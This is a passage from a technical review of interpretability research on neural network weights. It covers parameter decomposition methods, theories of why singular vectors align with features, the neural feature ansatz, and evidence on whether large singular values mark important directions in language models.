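Braun and colleagues look for such terms by training a set of components that must add up to the network's weights. As few components as possible should be necessary for any one input, and each should have low rank and involve few layers. Their method uses gradients to estimate how much each component influences the output, keeps only the most influential ones, and trains these to reproduce the original network's output.

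The method worked on toy models with five features in two dimensions and with 40 features in ten. The learned directions had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 with the true ones, although their lengths were about 7–11% too short. But the method required a lot of computation and worked only with carefully chosen settings, including the number of active components, which the researchers had to set in advance.

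*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the gradient estimates with random ablations. It splits each matrix into terms uvᵀ, like those of an SVD, but the terms can overlap and can outnumber the matrix's dimensions. A small auxiliary network predicts how important each term is for the current input, from 0 to 1. Training then weakens the unimportant terms by random amounts and penalises any change in the output. It also penalises high importance scores, so a term scores high only if weakening it would change the output. On the same toy models, the recovered directions matched the true ones almost perfectly, and their lengths were within about 1%.

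This approach also resists splitting a matrix into more terms than it needs. When the researchers inserted an identity matrix between the two halves of the toy model, the method used exactly as many terms for it as the matrix had dimensions. Extra terms would not help, because the terms must add up to the original matrix and the unimportant ones must be harmless when left in.

However, the result depends on how heavily training penalises importance. Bushnaq and colleagues studied a toy network that computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. With a moderate penalty, the method split the output matrix into 50 terms that always acted together. When terms always act together, their individual directions are as arbitrary as singular vectors with equal singular values. With a stronger penalty, the method produced roughly one term per function. The older method had also found about 100 components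 in this matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute that earlier result to a poorly chosen setting.

### Parameter decomposition in a language model

The 2026 method, VPD, extends this approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues compare it to an SVD that allows more terms than the matrix's rank and chooses them by their effects on the output. Training weakens unimportant terms at random and also searches for the most damaging combination of ablations. VPD started with 38,912 terms for the model's 24 weight matrices, and on average about 205 were important at each token position.

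A term can also span several attention heads, unlike a component from the SVD of a single head's matrix. In the second layer, one pair of terms made several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the pair's query term greatly reduced attention to those tokens, while removing most other query terms had very little effect.

VPD depends much less on dictionary size than transcoders do. In this test, the number of terms VPD used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available increased eightfold. Only 2.7% of the terms in the smallest version had more than one match in the largest.

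The decomposition is still incomplete. Keeping only the terms with nonzero importance raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Ablating the supposedly unimportant terms was not always harmless either. A 20-step search for a damaging combination found ablations that changed the predictions moderately (a KL divergence of 0.83), but a 320-step search found ablations that changed them drastically (a KL divergence of 40).

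VPD's results also depend on the random seed. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same model with different seeds and matched each direction from one run with the most similar direction from another. The table gives the average cosine similarity of these matches. In cross-layer transcoders, unlike ordinary ones, each direction can contribute to the outputs of several layers.

| Method | Average similarity between seeds |
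|---|---|
| Transcoders trained to match each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained to match each layer's output | 0.61 |
| VPD, input directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, output directions | 0.48 |
| Transcoders trained to match the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained to match the model's final output | 0.35 |
| VPD before training, input or output directions | 0.13 |

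Between seeds, VPD is more consistent than transcoders trained, like VPD, on the model's final output, but less consistent than transcoders trained in the usual way, to match each layer's output. An SVD of the same weights would give the same terms every time, apart from sign flips and tied singular values, because it requires the directions to be perpendicular. In the toy model, that requirement produces the same wrong answer every time. Consistency between seeds is therefore useful evidence, but not proof, that a method has found the right parts. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is always a single right answer, and suggest that a network may have many decompositions that describe its computation equally well.

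## Why would training align singular vectors with features?

For some simple models, researchers can prove which singular vectors training will produce, and these match either patterns in the training data or the features an attention head has to recognise. The proofs assume linear layers or evenly spread features. Real language models meet neither condition, and the evidence that their singular vectors align with features is indirect.

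### Linear networks learn one mode at a time

The simplest case is a network with two weight matrices and no nonlinear function between them, so that y = W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but training two is more complicated because each matrix's gradient depends on the other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how the weights change during training.

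If the inputs are whitened, the training data matter only through the input-output correlation matrix, the sum of yxᵀ over the examples. Each term suvᵀ of its SVD is a mode, linking an input pattern v to an output pattern u. Training strengthens each mode in the network until its strength reaches s. If the hidden layer has only k neurons, the trained network contains only the k strongest modes.

Suppose the weights start small and the modes do not interfere with each other. The strength a of a mode then grows, in suitable units of time, at the rate 2a(s − a), which gives

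a(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a₀),

where a₀ is the starting strength. The mode stays near zero for a while, rises quickly, and levels off at s. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns strong modes first.

For example, suppose a network has to list the attributes of a canary and a robin, whose inputs are perpendicular unit vectors. Both birds have wings, feathers and a beak, and lay eggs. Only the canary is yellow, and only the robin has a red breast. The correlation matrix has singular values 3 and 1. The first mode's input direction is along the sum of the two input vectors, and the second's is along their difference. The table shows the network during training, with each mode starting at a strength of 0.001. The last three columns show the network's outputs for the canary, which should end at 1, 1 and 0.

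| Time | First mode | Second mode | Wings | Yellow | Red breast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

At time 2, the network's output is almost right for wings but barely distinguishes the two colours.

These singular vectors do not depend on the neuron basis. In the solution that Saxe and colleagues study, any rotation of the hidden layer works equally well, so each hidden neuron can mix the two modes in any proportion. But the singular vectors are not necessarily what a researcher would call features, since neither input direction in the example is "canary" or "robin".

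The exact formula requires special starting weights that keep the modes separate, but in simulations, linear networks with small random starting weights also followed it closely. So did a nonlinear network, although Saxe and colleagues expect this to depend on the task. The order of learning also depends on the loss. In a simplified model of next-token prediction, *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) finds that the network learns all the modes at the same time under a weighted version of the squared loss.

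### Word vectors and co-occurrence

Something similar happens in word2vec, a shallow model that learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it. Karkada and colleagues showed in 2025 that such models learn the leading eigenvectors of a normalised co-occurrence matrix, according to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026). The matrix's entry for words i and j is approximately

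log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))],

which is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict. The number of dimensions determines how many eigenvectors the model can represent. As *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* explains, adding dimensions brings in progressively finer patterns.

Here too, the coordinate axes are arbitrary, because rotating all the vectors together leaves their dot products unchanged. The eigenvectors are not arbitrary, but they may still be hard to interpret. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) studies a model of language in which each word has several two-valued attributes, such as singular or plural. Some eigenvectors encode the product of two or more attributes, and eight attributes give 28 possible pairs and 56 possible triples. The eigenvector for the product of number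 and gender, for example, would group feminine plurals with masculine singulars, a real pattern in the statistics that few people would call a concept.

### A toy model with an attention head

The evidence that singular vectors matter is strongest in attention heads, which neither of these models has. To study alignment in a head, Franco and colleagues added one to the toy model of superposition. Each token's vector is a sum of the features present in that token. They trained the model to recover the features from the vector and to make the head attend to a token when a particular pair of features is present, one at each position. The model learns the feature directions and the QK matrix together, so the researchers can compare them directly.

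The experiment began with 20 features in ten dimensions. Without the head, the features formed ten pairs of opposite directions. When the head was trained to respond to a single pair of features, the QK matrix developed one large singular value, whose left and right singular vectors pointed along the two features. Those two features also became perpendicular to all the others.

The same happened with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 feature pairs for the head to recognise. Each feature pair aligned with its own pair of singular vectors, and the singular value reflected how strongly the head was supposed to respond to that feature pair.

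In a smaller model with four pairs, features aligned with singular vectors in order of importance, much as linear networks learn their strongest modes first. The first left singular vector settled by about step 1,500. The second kept moving until about step 4,000, and its feature then turned abruptly to match it. Alignment also appeared with other numbers of features, head sizes, context lengths and random seeds. Features did not align when they were so rare that the relevant pairs hardly ever occurred.

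In these experiments, the pairs had different target strengths. If two pairs had had the same strength, their singular values could also have been equal, which would have made the individual singular vectors arbitrary.

### The whitened features

Franco and colleagues also prove which QK matrix minimises the attention loss when the features are fixed and only one pair matters. Let the columns of X be the features that can occur at the attending position, and the columns of Y those that can occur at the attended position. The head should respond to the pair x₁ and y₁. With QK matrix Ω, the entry in row i and column j of XᵀΩY is the amount that features xᵢ and yⱼ together contribute to the attention score. Ideally, XᵀΩY would have a 1 in its top-left entry and zeros everywhere else.

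That is usually impossible when there are more features than dimensions. But multiplying both sides by X on the left and Yᵀ on the right gives an equation with a solution:

Σ_X Ω Σ_Y = x₁y₁ᵀ, so Ω = (Σ_X⁻¹x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ,

where Σ_X = XXᵀ and Σ_Y = YYᵀ. This is also the least-squares approximation to the ideal. It has rank one, and its singular vectors point along Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and Σ_Y⁻¹y₁, which Franco and colleagues call the whitened features.

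The theorem takes a multiple of this matrix as the target and shows that the loss has no other minimum:

1. The loss is lowest only if the head's attention weights always equal the target's.
2. Equal attention weights mean that the two sets of scores can differ only by a constant for each attending token.
3. The differences between scores must therefore match for every combination of tokens. If the features span the whole space, this determines every entry of Ω.

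The target is therefore rank-one and whitened by assumption. The proof shows that training would recover such a target, but not that predicting text would give a head one.

Whitening can turn a singular vector away from its feature. Suppose x₁ = (1, 0) and the only other feature is x₂ = (0.5, 0.87), 60° away. The whitened version of x₁ points along (0.87, −0.5), which is 30° from x₁ and perpendicular to x₂, so it can detect x₁ without responding to x₂. It is less suitable for steering, because adding it to an activation adds x₁ but also subtracts some of x₂. Multiplying the whitened vector by Σ_X recovers the direction of x₁.

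Features are isotropic if Σ_X is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning they are spread equally in all directions. In that case, whitening changes only their lengths, and the singular vectors match the features exactly. Isotropic features need not be perpendicular. For example, three features at 120° to each other in a plane are isotropic, so a head that detects one of them will have a singular vector in that feature's direction.

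### Why other features move out of the way

When a head detects several features, its singular vectors can match all of them only if the features are perpendicular to each other. In the toy model, training makes them perpendicular. Franco and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction loss, which penalises interference between features. They prove that once one pair has aligned, a second pair's feature will become perpendicular to the first pair's if this does not make the attention pattern less accurate.

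However, the proof adds an explicit penalty on the overlap between features, which makes the result unsurprising. Language models have no such penalty, because they are trained to predict text rather than to reconstruct a list of features. They may still benefit from avoiding interference. But Prieto and colleagues found that interference can help when features often occur together, so related features may not become perpendicular.

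### Unevenly spread features

Franco and colleagues measured how far GPT-2 small is from isotropy, using the directions of sparse autoencoders trained on it as stand-ins for its features. The largest relative deviation of Σ_X from a multiple of the identity was between 10 and 55, depending on the layer. Their theorem for approximately isotropic features guarantees some alignment only if this deviation is below about 0.11 for both sets of features, so it gives no guarantee for GPT-2 small.

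The evidence for alignment at realistic levels of deviation comes from another toy-model experiment. The researchers fixed the features, stretched them along one random direction by an amount comparable to GPT-2's deviation, and trained only the head. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75. Correcting for whitening raised the average further.

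This figure is less impressive than it looks. The model had only ten dimensions, and the measure took the best match among ten perpendicular singular vectors, so a random direction would score about 0.61 on average. The experiment also began with features for which exact alignment was possible and distorted them along only one direction, whereas real features could be uneven in many directions at once.

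Alignment can also occur with rotary position encoding. In a version of the toy model with this encoding, singular vectors of the QK matrix at distance zero still aligned with the features. The model placed features whose importance did not depend on position in slowly rotating planes, and features whose importance depended on position in the plane that rotated at the matching rate.

### More feature pairs than the head has dimensions

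Franco and colleagues also trained small heads on up to twice as many feature pairs as the head had dimensions, too many for each pair to have its own singular vectors. Most singular vectors still matched one feature each. The least important features all shared the singular vector with the smallest singular value.

The head can't distinguish features that share a singular vector, so it may respond to a feature from one pair together with a feature from another. Nobody knows how many features a typical head in a language model responds to. If a head with 64 dimensions responds to several hundred, and the pattern in the toy model continues, most features would have no singular vector of their own, although the most important ones would.

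### Signs of alignment in Pythia and GPT-2

If singular vectors align with features and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms of the SVD should account for a head's attention. Franco and colleagues tested this prediction on Pythia-160M checkpoints from different stages of training, using one IOI sentence and 12 heads that earlier work had linked to the task. They decomposed relative attention, which compares a token's score with those of the other tokens.

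To measure how concentrated the terms are, they divided the square of the average absolute term by the average squared term. For 64 terms, this ratio is 1 if all have the same size and 1/64 if only one is nonzero. For independent draws from a normal distribution, it would be about 0.64.

The terms became more concentrated during training. By the end, one to four singular vectors typically accounted for a head's relative attention, although some heads needed more. The largest contributions often came from terms with small singular values, so a few dominant singular values cannot explain the concentration.

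The concentration disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values the same, so the singular values alone do not produce it. But the rotation also changes the QK matrix, so this control does not compare two ways of splitting the same score. A rotation that leaves the matrix unchanged, like the one suggested earlier for learned masks, would be a more direct test.

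The researchers tested GPT-2 small on 128 IOI sentences, but only after training. Most heads needed few singular vectors, and the number depended on the head's role. These counts are weaker evidence than the concentration measure because the counting method favours small sets.

Sparse attention is consistent with alignment but does not prove it, because the researchers did not observe the real features in either model. A singular vector might respond to a blend of ten features that usually occur together in names, and on IOI sentences it would produce a single large term, just as if it matched one feature. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular vectors may follow directions that many features share. Testing alignment directly would require a language model with known features. The theorem predicts that the singular vectors of such a model would match the whitened features more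 closely than the features themselves.

### The neural feature ansatz

A second theory concerns the weight matrices of ordinary layers. Suppose a layer with weights W receives input h, and the network's output is a single number f. The gradient ∇f(h) points in the direction in which a small change to h increases f fastest. Averaging ∇f∇fᵀ over the training examples gives the average gradient outer product (AGOP). Its leading eigenvectors are the directions along which small changes to h change f most, on average.

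The neural feature ansatz (a proposed relationship that serves as a starting assumption) states that, after training,

WᵀW ∝ AGOP^α

for some positive power α. The eigenvectors of WᵀW are the right singular vectors of W, and raising a matrix to a power does not change its eigenvectors. If the ansatz holds, the directions a layer reads most strongly are the ones to which the output is most sensitive. Singular vectors would then say something about causal influence, at least for small changes.

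*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) proposed the ansatz without the power. In networks with five hidden layers trained on 121 classification tasks, the median correlation between corresponding entries of the two matrices was above 0.85.

They also trained a network to detect lipstick in photographs of faces. The diagonal entries of both matrices were unexpectedly large for pixels around the eyes, and the network did rely on the eyes. Giving everyone in the test photographs the same eyes lowered accuracy by 27.2%, while giving them the same lips lowered it by 3.7%. But diagonal entries describe single pixels, so this test does not show whether singular vectors are better units than pixels.

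Some agreement between WᵀW and the AGOP is automatic. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a layer's input h is Wᵀ times the gradient with respect to Wh. The AGOP therefore equals WᵀQW, where Q is the average gradient outer product for Wh. If Q is a multiple of the identity matrix, the AGOP is proportional to WᵀW even in an untrained network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues subtracted the initial weights before computing WᵀW to focus the comparison on what training had changed.

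Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) prove in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* that the ansatz holds exactly for some linear networks. A linear network's gradient is the same for every input, so with two layers the AGOP is W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁. If the layers are balanced, meaning W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂, this becomes W₁ᵀW₁W₁ᵀW₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)², so the ansatz holds with α = 1/2. The same argument for L layers gives α = 1/L.

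Gradient descent with very small steps keeps balanced layers balanced, and weight decay gradually balances layers that start out unbalanced. In one of Tansley and colleagues' examples with five linear layers, training raised the cosine similarity between the two sides of the ansatz from 0.915 to 1.000. Because the similarity was already high before training, a high value alone doesn't show that a network has learned the relationship.

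A small nonlinear network can violate the ansatz even if it computes the right function. Suppose the function is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), and x₁ and x₂ are independently positive half the time. A network with two hidden neurons can compute it with W equal to the identity matrix, so WᵀW is also the identity. But the AGOP has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5), and no positive power of it is a multiple of the identity. Adding a third neuron with input weights (1, 1) and an output weight of zero leaves the function unchanged but makes the ansatz hold exactly with α = 1.

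### When weights and sensitivity share directions

*A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Nyström, 2026) studies the weaker condition that WᵀW and the AGOP have the same eigenvectors, whatever their eigenvalues. Two symmetric matrices A and B share a complete set of perpendicular eigenvectors exactly when AB = BA, so the commutator AB − BA measures how far they are from sharing eigenvectors.

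The two-neuron example meets this condition, but only because every direction is an eigenvector of the identity matrix. Doubling the first neuron's input weights and halving its output weight leaves the function and the AGOP unchanged. The right singular vectors of W are then the two coordinate axes, at 45° to the AGOP's eigenvectors, (1, 1) and (1, −1). These singular vectors correspond to the two separate terms of the function, while the AGOP's eigenvectors, which are the directions of greatest and least sensitivity, mix them. Disagreement with the AGOP therefore does not always count against the singular vectors.

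A small commutator can also hide disagreement. For singular vectors with singular values σᵢ and σⱼ, the corresponding entry of the commutator is

σᵢσⱼ(σⱼ² − σᵢ²)qᵢⱼ,

where qᵢⱼ is the amount by which Q mixes the two left singular vectors. The same amount of mixing counts about 140 times as much for singular values of 3 and 1 as for singular values of 1 and 0.9.

Nyström traces the disagreement within a layer to four sources:

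- disagreement in the next layer, which affects the gradients that reach this one;
- a lack of balance between the two layers' weights;
- differences between inputs in how sensitive the output is to each direction;
- the nonlinear function, which switches different neurons on for different inputs.

All four are zero in a balanced linear network, which explains why the ansatz works there. *Flag Varieties* (2026) measures a related commutator that involves the nonlinear function. This commutator is zero by definition in a linear network, and it was above zero in both of the nonlinear networks in the paper's main comparison.

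In Nyström's experiments with small ReLU networks, alignment did not improve as loss fell. When the loss of a network with four hidden layers fell from a tenth to a thousandth of its starting value, a normalised measure of the commutator rose from 0.013 to 0.020 in the first layer and hardly changed in the others. In the middle layers, the sources partly cancelled, so their total was about 30% of the sum of their separate sizes. Results were similar on two public datasets, one on concrete strength and one on the heating needs of simulated buildings.

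Wider networks had smaller commutators. In the second layer, the measure was 0.056 with 16 neurons per layer, 0.031 with 32, and 0.017 with 64, which is close to what chance would produce. A rough calculation gives 1 divided by the width, or 0.063, 0.031 and 0.016, for a random square weight matrix and a single random direction of sensitivity. The small commutators are therefore little evidence that training aligned these layers' singular vectors with the directions that matter to the output.

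## Does a larger singular value mean a more important direction?

A larger singular value does not reliably mean a more important direction. Deleting the largest singular values of a weight matrix usually does the most damage to a language model, but some of the smallest values matter more than those in the middle. Fine-tuning can also add large singular values that the new task hardly needs.

### Error in the matrix and error in the loss

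The assumption that larger singular values mark more important directions rests on a theorem by Eckart, Young and Mirsky that the largest terms of a matrix's singular value decomposition give its best low-rank approximation. Keeping the k largest terms also guarantees, without any data, that the output for an input of length 1 changes by at most σₖ₊₁, the largest singular value dropped. But the theorem doesn't account for which inputs are common, or for whether some output errors do more harm than others of the same size.

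Suppose we delete one term σuvᵀ from a trained matrix. If the loss is near a minimum and the change is small, the average loss rises by roughly

½ × σ² × (average of (v·x)²) × h,

where x is the layer's input and h is the curvature of the loss along u, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the output moves in that direction. Here are two terms of an invented matrix:

| | Term 1 | Term 2 |
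|---|---|---|
| Singular value σ | 10 | 1 |
| Squared error in the matrix if deleted | 100 | 1 |
| Average squared input along v | 0.01 | 25 |
| Average squared error in the output if deleted | 1 | 25 |
| Curvature of the loss along u | 100 | 2 |
| Rise in the loss if deleted | 50 | 25 |

If we can keep only one term, keeping term 1 minimises the error in the matrix. Keeping term 2 minimises the error in the output, because typical inputs are much larger along its input direction. But the loss is so sensitive to term 1's output that keeping term 1 minimises the loss, which means that choosing the term with the larger singular value gives the right answer here only by coincidence.

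Some compression methods now directly estimate how removing a singular value affects the loss. *SVD-Surgeon* (Safari and Hutter, 2026) treats each singular value as a parameter, uses the loss's second derivatives to choose which ones to remove, and adjusts the rest to compensate. Adding this step to an existing SVD-based compressor gave a better trade-off between size and accuracy in LLaMA 2-7B and the OPT models, without retraining.

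The same dependence on inputs explains how the largest contributions to an attention score can come from small singular values, as Franco and colleagues found in Pythia-160M.

### Small differences between likely words

In the unembedding matrix, the order of the singular values does not match the importance of the directions. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studied ten models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. Xu folded the normalisation gains into the matrix and subtracted the average over the vocabulary, since adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the next-token probabilities. Xu then sorted the singular directions into 20 equal bands and replaced the final vector's component in one band with its average over other texts.

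Changes along the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did. But on average they changed the predicted probabilities and raised the loss several times as much as the random changes did.

A singular value of the unembedding gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, while a prediction depends mostly on a few likely tokens. Suppose a model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of about one half each after "She poured the milk into the". Raising one of their logits by a small amount ε and lowering the other by ε changes the logits by a squared distance of 2ε² and the prediction by a KL divergence of about ε²/2. Doing the same to two very unlikely tokens changes the logits just as much but hardly changes the prediction. A direction that separates "cup" from "glass" can therefore be important for this prediction and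 still have a small singular value, if most other tokens do not differ along it.

The effect is uneven. Depending on the model, the bottom band changed the prediction more than random changes did in only 47–68% of texts, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss. The effect still matters in practice. In Xu's experiments, truncating the unembedding by singular value changed the logits less than removing random directions did, but it raised the loss more. Choosing which of the same directions to remove by their effect on the prediction worked better than choosing at random.

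No later layer can compensate for a change at the unembedding, so the result may not carry over to matrices deeper in the network.

### What noise looks like

A matrix of random numbers also has large and small singular values, so size alone is no sign of learning. Random matrix theory supplies a baseline. Take a large m by n matrix, with m no greater than n, whose entries are independent and have mean zero and standard deviation s. Nearly all its singular values lie between

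ν₋ = s(√n − √m) and ν₊ = s(√n + √m).

Within this band, they follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, whose density at ν is

√((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (πs²mν).

For example, the MLP input matrix in GPT-2 small has 768 columns and 3,072 rows. If its entries were noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, its singular values would lie between about 0.55 and 1.66. A square 768 by 768 matrix with the same kind of entries would have singular values between 0 and about 1.11, packed most densely near zero. A singular value of 0.1 would therefore be ordinary in the square matrix but below the range noise would produce in the MLP matrix.

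Researchers usually interpret singular values outside the band as learned structure. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, tested this interpretation on BERT, Pythia 410M and Llama 3.1 8B. The query, key and value matrices had singular values above the band, while those of the attention output matrices were mostly inside it. In BERT and Pythia, the MLP input matrices had singular values both above and below the band.

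Staats and colleagues then compared each right singular vector with the principal components of the layer's inputs and recorded the highest cosine similarity. In one BERT layer, vectors with singular values above or below the band reached more than 0.5, while those inside it had much lower similarities. Random directions in that 768-dimensional space would reach about 0.12. In Pythia, the vectors with large singular values began to match the principal components within the first thousand training steps, and those with the smallest began much later.

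These matches show that training has adapted the outlying directions to the data, but the directions may still matter little to the output, because a principal component can capture variation that the model hardly uses.

The contrast between value and output matrices is also hard to interpret, because both spectra depend on the arbitrary coordinates inside each head. Applying the same band to their product doesn't solve the problem, because the entries of a product of two noise matrices are not independent.

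### Heavy tails as a measure of quality

In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) and later work, Martin and Mahoney used the spectrum of a layer's weight matrix W to judge how well the layer had been trained. They found that in well-trained networks the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW often have a heavy tail, with a density roughly proportional to λ^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail, with more very large eigenvalues. In their account, most layers of a good model have an α between 2 and 6, a lower value is a sign of overfitting, and a higher one is a sign that the layer has learned too little. Other researchers have since used α to decide how much to prune each layer, when to stop training and which learning rates to use.

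Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, tested whether α predicts performance. They trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks reached about 97% accuracy, and each layer's average α fell between 3.8 and 4.8, as Martin and Mahoney's account predicts. The researchers then replaced one layer at a time, either with its own weights from before training or with new random weights.

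Many networks stayed accurate when the researchers reset a middle layer to its initial weights, even though this moved the layer's α far outside the recommended range. Some networks became much less accurate when a layer received new random weights, even though that layer's α was about 5. They report similar results for larger image and language models, including the billion-parameter Pythia.

A reset layer is untrained, so a high α arguably describes it correctly. That would support using α as a sign of training, but not as a predictor of accuracy. Even as a sign of training, α is unreliable, because a small share of purely random 512 by 512 layers also had an α between 2 and 6.

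Doubling the weights and biases of one ReLU layer and halving the weights of the next doubles every singular value of the first layer's weight matrix without changing the network's output, so neither the matrix's largest singular value nor its total size can measure quality. This rescaling does not change α.

### What happens when the small values go

Deleting part of the spectrum is a more direct test, and two well-known studies seem to disagree about the result. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) replaced single weight matrices with low-rank approximations, a method called LASER. They searched for the best matrix, layer and rank on a fifth of each dataset and tested the choice on the rest. Without further training, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, improved from 13.1% to 24.0% accuracy on a set of factual questions. Staats and colleagues instead deleted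 one tenth of each spectrum at a time and found that the smallest values could be surprisingly important.

| Model and test | Small components removed from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, factual questions | one late MLP matrix | accuracy rose from 13.1% to 24.0% |
| GPT-J, factual questions | one early MLP matrix | loss rose |
| GPT-J, general text | one MLP input matrix | perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.0 |
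| Pythia, general text | all MLP input or all MLP output matrices | perplexity rose more than when a middle tenth was removed |
| BERT, yes-or-no questions | nearly all matrices, before fine-tuning | accuracy barely changed |
| BERT, yes-or-no questions | nearly all matrices, after fine-tuning | accuracy fell sharply |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better.

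Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different tasks. Removing small components made both GPT-J and Pythia worse on general text, but it made GPT-J better at answering questions, mostly about facts that appeared rarely in its training data. Where LASER corrected an answer, the original model had usually given a common word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the small components, the model gave either a common word or a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue.

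*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) offers a similar explanation. Common words often follow a word like "in", whatever the subject, so a component that promotes them can help on a test of ordinary text but hurt on a test of question answering, where it can hide the answer.

The effect of removing singular values also depends on the layer and the type of matrix. In GPT-J, reducing the rank of MLP matrices did harm in early layers and began to help only around layer 20. Staats and colleagues removed singular values from every layer at once, so any benefit from the late layers would have been mixed with damage to the early ones. Attention matrices were less sensitive to losing their smallest singular values. Sharma and colleagues could reduce their rank drastically with little effect, and in Pythia's query, key and value matrices, removing smaller singular values did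 less damage. Staats and colleagues suggest that small singular values can carry information in MLP matrices because these matrices are not square. Their singular values therefore all start well above zero, and training can lower one to weaken a direction relative to the others.

Staats and colleagues propose that small singular values become important mainly through fine-tuning. The BERT results fit this idea, but they could also arise because a model can repair the damage from losing components only if it is fine-tuned afterwards. The Pythia model had not been fine-tuned, and its smallest MLP singular values still mattered.

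LASER's gains also varied widely. Llama 2 improved from 44.8% to 63.4% on one reasoning test, but GPT-J fell from 19.6% to 19.5% on a set of harder questions. GPT-J's accuracy at identifying gender from short biographies rose from 70.9% to 97.5%, even though its loss got worse.

### Large values that a task does not need

Fine-tuning usually changes the singular values of a language model very little. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that training after pretraining multiplied them all by nearly the same factor. Replacing the fine-tuned model's singular values with scaled values from the original model left scores on mathematics and general knowledge almost the same. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), restoring the original singular values also had a negligible effect, and the changes were not concentrated among the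 largest or the smallest values. Most of what a model learns in fine-tuning must therefore be in its singular vectors.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is an exception to this pattern. It keeps the original matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices B and A, so that the layer uses W₀ + cBA, where c is a constant. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA often creates "intruder dimensions", which are singular vectors of the new matrix that have a low cosine similarity with every singular vector of the old one. Such a vector can still lie in the space spanned by the old singular vectors. If it is spread evenly over 4,096 of them, its cosine similarity with each is only 0.016.

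Intruder dimensions often appeared among the ten largest terms of a matrix, but fully fine-tuned models almost never had any there. To test what intruders do, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the singular value of the largest intruder in each matrix. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, cutting these values to 30% of their size lowered accuracy on the new task by 0.1% and reversed a third of the forgetting, measured by how much fine-tuning had worsened the model's predictions of pretraining text. When they instead reduced similar singular values belonging to original singular vectors, forgetting increased.

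This control separates importance from size because the original large terms and the intruders contributed about equally to the matrix. The model needed the original terms to predict general text. The intruders mostly interfered with those predictions, and the model could still do the new task when they were much weaker.

Despite its intruders, LoRA usually caused less forgetting than training all the weights when a model learned one task. But when RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, learned six tasks in sequence with LoRA, the intruders accumulated and the model lost more of its earlier abilities than it did when all the weights were trained.

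### Does reinforcement learning avoid the large directions?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model is trained on problems whose answers a program can check. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this training mostly changes weights away from the principal directions, those with the largest singular values. In the Qwen models tested, the singular values stayed almost the same and the leading singular subspaces barely rotated. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, rotated those subspaces much more.

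Any sufficiently small update leaves a well-separated subspace nearly in place, and Zhu and colleagues themselves theorize that reinforcement learning keeps each update small. A small rotation therefore does not by itself show that training avoids these directions.

They also looked at individual weights, labeling the largest entries of each matrix's low-rank approximation "principal weights". Reinforcement learning changed these less often than expected by chance. However, the models store numbers with only two or three significant digits, so rounding can erase a small change to a large weight. Principal weights also depend on the coordinates in which the matrix is stored, unlike the leading singular subspaces.

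Training experiments give better support. When Zhu and colleagues trained only the top half of the principal weights, training went worse than with any other selection. Training only the small or non-principal weights, about 70% of the total, closely reproduced ordinary training.

*GCPO* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured every update during training instead of only the total. On average, 93.8% of an update's squared size lay outside the principal directions on both the input and output sides in Qwen3-8B, and 97.7% did in GLM4-9B. These averages alone do not show that updates avoid the principal directions, because most of the space lies outside them too. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an update with no preferred direction would have 99.6% of its squared size outside if eight directions on each side count as principal, and 93.8% if 128 do.

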